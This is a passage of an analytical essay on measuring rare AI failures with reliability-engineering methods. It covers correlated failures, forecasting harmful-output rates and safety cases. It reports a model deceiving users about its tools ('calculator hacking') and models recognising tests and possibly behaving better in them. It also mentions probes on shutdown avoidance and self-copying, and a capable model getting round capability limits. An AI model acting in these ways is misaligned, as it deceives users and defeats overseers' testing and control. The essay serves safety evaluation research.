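The rule of three puts an upper bound on the average failure rate but doesn't show whether failures will come one at a time or all at once. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies of a model can respond differently to the same prompt. This variation is aleatory, like the variation among detonators. But every copy has the same weights, so an input that reliably causes one copy to fail will reliably cause the others to fail too. In this respect, the copies resemble the National Academies' scenario in which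 every device works or every device fails.

Suppose a model always fails when it meets a particular error message, which appears in one use in 10,000. A million ordinary uses would produce about 100 failures. If a software update then made the message appear in half of all uses, the model would immediately start failing half the time. The test results would have been correct for the old mix of uses, but the developer would have had no warning.

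Identical copies also make poor backups. Suppose one copy does a task and two others check it, and each checker misses one harmful act in 100. If they miss acts independently, both miss the same act once in 10,000. If they always miss the same acts, the second checker adds nothing. If the second misses half of the acts the first misses, both miss one in 200, which is 50 times the rate for independent checkers.

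*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one base model can fail together on the same inputs. Using different models should help, but probably less than people expect. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found long ago that programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by 23 AI models and again found substantial shared failure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Developers should therefore measure how often their checkers fail together instead of counting how many companies made them.

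This is also a problem for society as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all of them. But a developer who finds a flaw in one copy of a model has found it in every copy and can fix them all together, whereas warheads usually have to be repaired one by one.

### Predicting failures too rare to count

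Sandia's engineers needed far fewer tests when they measured performance instead of counting passes and failures. Similarly, AI researchers can sometimes use a model's word probabilities to calculate the chance that a prompt will get a harmful answer, without waiting for a failure, even if the prompt has already gotten 9,999 harmless answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict risk in deployments much larger than the test. They call the chance that a prompt produces the bad behavior its elicitation probability. Their method has three main steps:

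1. Measure the elicitation probability of 100 to 1,000 test prompts.
2. Take the ten riskiest prompts and fit a line to how the highest probability rises with the number of prompts. (The line is straight only after a double logarithm.)
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the probability is 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

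Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were within that range, but some very large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, and the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

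To study conduct more directly, they gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Where no test instructions had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. But a model's answer to such a question may not match what it would do given a real opportunity.

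The method assumes that the extreme cases continue the trend of the ten riskiest test prompts. The K-factor similarly relies on a bell curve, but here the researchers could check the assumption over increases of up to a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts come from the same source as real ones. Attackers adapt, so this second assumption is more plausible for ordinary users than for people trying to cause harm.

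Another approach is to deliberately make the model give harmful answers more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this by altering the model's internal signals. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered model. If half the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than simple counting needs.

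They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, rewording raised the model Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 in 100. In QMU terms, this is a cliff, and a margin measured on one wording may not exist for another. The experiments used fairly small models and single questions, so the figures may not apply to large models working as agents.

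Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how often a model still fails after its developers have trained it to fail less, in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They mathematically reverse the effect of that training until failures are common, measure the failure rate, and extrapolate back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labeled answers for each measurement, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. Some of the true rates were below 1 in 10,000.

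Extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, and in one exception the estimate was about eight times too low. Reweighting the answers, as Angell and colleagues do, avoids that assumption but requires the altered model to fail in the same ways as the original. In one task it didn't, and the reweighted estimate was almost 80 times too low. The researchers could discover this only by doing the count that the method was supposed to replace. An analyst who relied on the estimate would have missed an unlisted failure mode. The tests also covered only short pieces of code from one small model.

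For ordinary misbehavior, developers can check their forecasts after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its tools. They examined about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

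When the rate of a type of misbehavior changed by at least half after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. These figures include only the types that both methods covered. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

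These results allow a developer to base U on a record of past errors instead of judgment. The errors are multiples, so it makes sense to compare logarithms. Suppose the simulation predicts 1 case per 100,000 and the developer will accept 10, a margin of a factor of ten. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Then:

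- Using the median error: M/U = log 10/log 1.5 ≈ 5.7
- Using the worst error for GPT-5.4: M/U = log 10/log 21 ≈ 0.8

A cautious developer should use something close to the worst error, since half of all forecasts miss by more than the median. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that fixing those differences would have reduced the worst error to about 2.5, which would raise the ratio to 2.5 as well.

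This is the strongest case for applying QMU to AI behavior, but it doesn't extend to catastrophes. OpenAI says the simulation method can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also can't show how a model would use a capability that no earlier model had.

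### When the model can recognize a test

Unlike a warhead, an AI model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked which came from tests. It labeled as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from traditional tests and 5.38 percent of those from real conversations. These results measure whether the model can recognize a test, not whether it behaves better during one.

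If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, U includes an error that more trials won't reduce. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes every trial, a clean run provides no evidence about its behavior in real use. If it recognizes 99 percent of 10,000 trials, only the other 100 provide such evidence, so the upper bound after a clean run is about 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. That bound allows up to 30,000 harmful acts in a million uses instead of 300.

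The truth is probably less extreme, but a developer who can't estimate the effect has no sound basis for a small U. Replaying real conversations helps a great deal, because GPT-5.2 labeled simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to do something catastrophic, so testers have to stage one, and the model is likely to recognize a staged chance as a test more easily than a real one.

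### Harm without a known limit

A margin for conduct also depends on T, which is hard to choose without knowing how bad a failure could be. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI differs from most engineering in this respect. Bridge builders can estimate the worst outcome of a collapse fairly well, and it won't kill a billion people. AI developers discuss outcomes as extreme as human extinction and don't know when such outcomes might become possible. Collman and colleagues conclude that developers don't know the bounds they are working in.

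Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They argue that the frameworks listed recognizable dangers and then treated the list as if it covered the whole risk. Anthropic, for example, promised in its policy to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, but left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because people didn't yet understand such AI well enough. They object that poor understanding is a reason to assign a large uncertainty, not to leave the danger out.

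This is a strong criticism, and it applies equally to QMU's lists of failure modes. The statistics are also much less useful when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a failure could kill all 8 billion people, and a developer wants the expected number of deaths to be below one. T must then be less than 1 in 8 billion, and the developer would need about 24 billion trials without a failure to demonstrate this by counting.

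Collman and colleagues do want companies to estimate the total risk, including from unknown dangers, and to state how much they would accept. They expect honest figures to show that the companies should stop. They object to frameworks that imply low risk without stating a figure that anyone could challenge. The companies have since revised several of these frameworks, so the details are out of date, but few publish an estimate of total risk.

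Safety cases are one way to include what trial counts leave out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* acknowledges that traditional safety cases assume a stable system with known failure modes. But developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training, and a supplier may change the model without telling the company that uses it. The paper proposes updating the safety argument continuously and, where no absolute standard exists, comparing the AI with whatever it replaces. The comparison works well for a system that scores bids for government contracts, because officials already make mistakes that can be measured, but there is no comparable baseline for a model that could escape human control.

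Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have misunderstood safety cases. Developers often call a model safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights don't crash. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover a system from design to retirement. This is good advice, because passing every test is only weak evidence that a system is free of rare failures. But AI developers often don't know why a training method improves conduct, whereas aircraft designers know why their decisions make a crash less likely.

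*Safe AI* proposes to base safety engineering on measuring each source of uncertainty and reducing it to a tolerable level, during operation as well as design. In its main example, an automatic braking system takes more measurements before it acts if its estimate of another car's position is too uncertain. This should help with errors caused by uncertainty, but it would help less with a model that correctly identifies what its operators want and does something else.

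The most convincing reply to the argument about unlimited harm is to limit what the system can do. *Safe AI* describes engineers who restrict an AI's functions, or add a conventional controller that takes over when a monitor detects an unsafe action. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent and lets each spend at most $1,000 a day. If every copy fails on the same day, the company loses at most $1 million. It can afford that loss even if p is 1, so it no longer needs to know p.

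However, a model that is good at hacking might get around the limit. *Safe AI* also admits that such restrictions suit only a fairly small class of systems, because they remove much of the autonomy that makes AI useful. A company that wants a model to run its research or defend its network can't cap the possible damage as easily.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers can test forecasts of rare behavior against larger counts, including counts for large models doing long tasks. Developers can compare their predictions with what happens after each release and publish the errors. They can measure how often two models miss the same harmful act. None of this requires a dangerous experiment, and the results would show which values of U are too small.

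Experiments could partly settle how much a model's behavior depends on recognizing that it is being tested. Researchers could give a model the same chance to misbehave harmlessly in an obvious test and in a realistic conversation, then compare what it does. A large difference would show that ordinary test results are misleading. A small difference would be reassuring about minor misbehavior but would not show what the model would do when the stakes were real.

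It is harder to tell whether good conduct on safe inputs carries over to catastrophic ones. Carlsmith suggests studying similar transitions that are safe, such as giving a model new powers that fall short of dangerous ones. If conduct often changed at these smaller steps, developers would have good reason not to take the larger one. Even if they saw no change, they would still have to judge whether the larger step was similar enough to the smaller ones, much as weapon designers judge whether a new warhead is "close" to the ones they tested.

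Evidence can't settle how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable, or who should decide. Regulators set the acceptable risk for reactors and the waste repository, but when a company chooses T for an AI system, many of the people a catastrophe would affect have no say.
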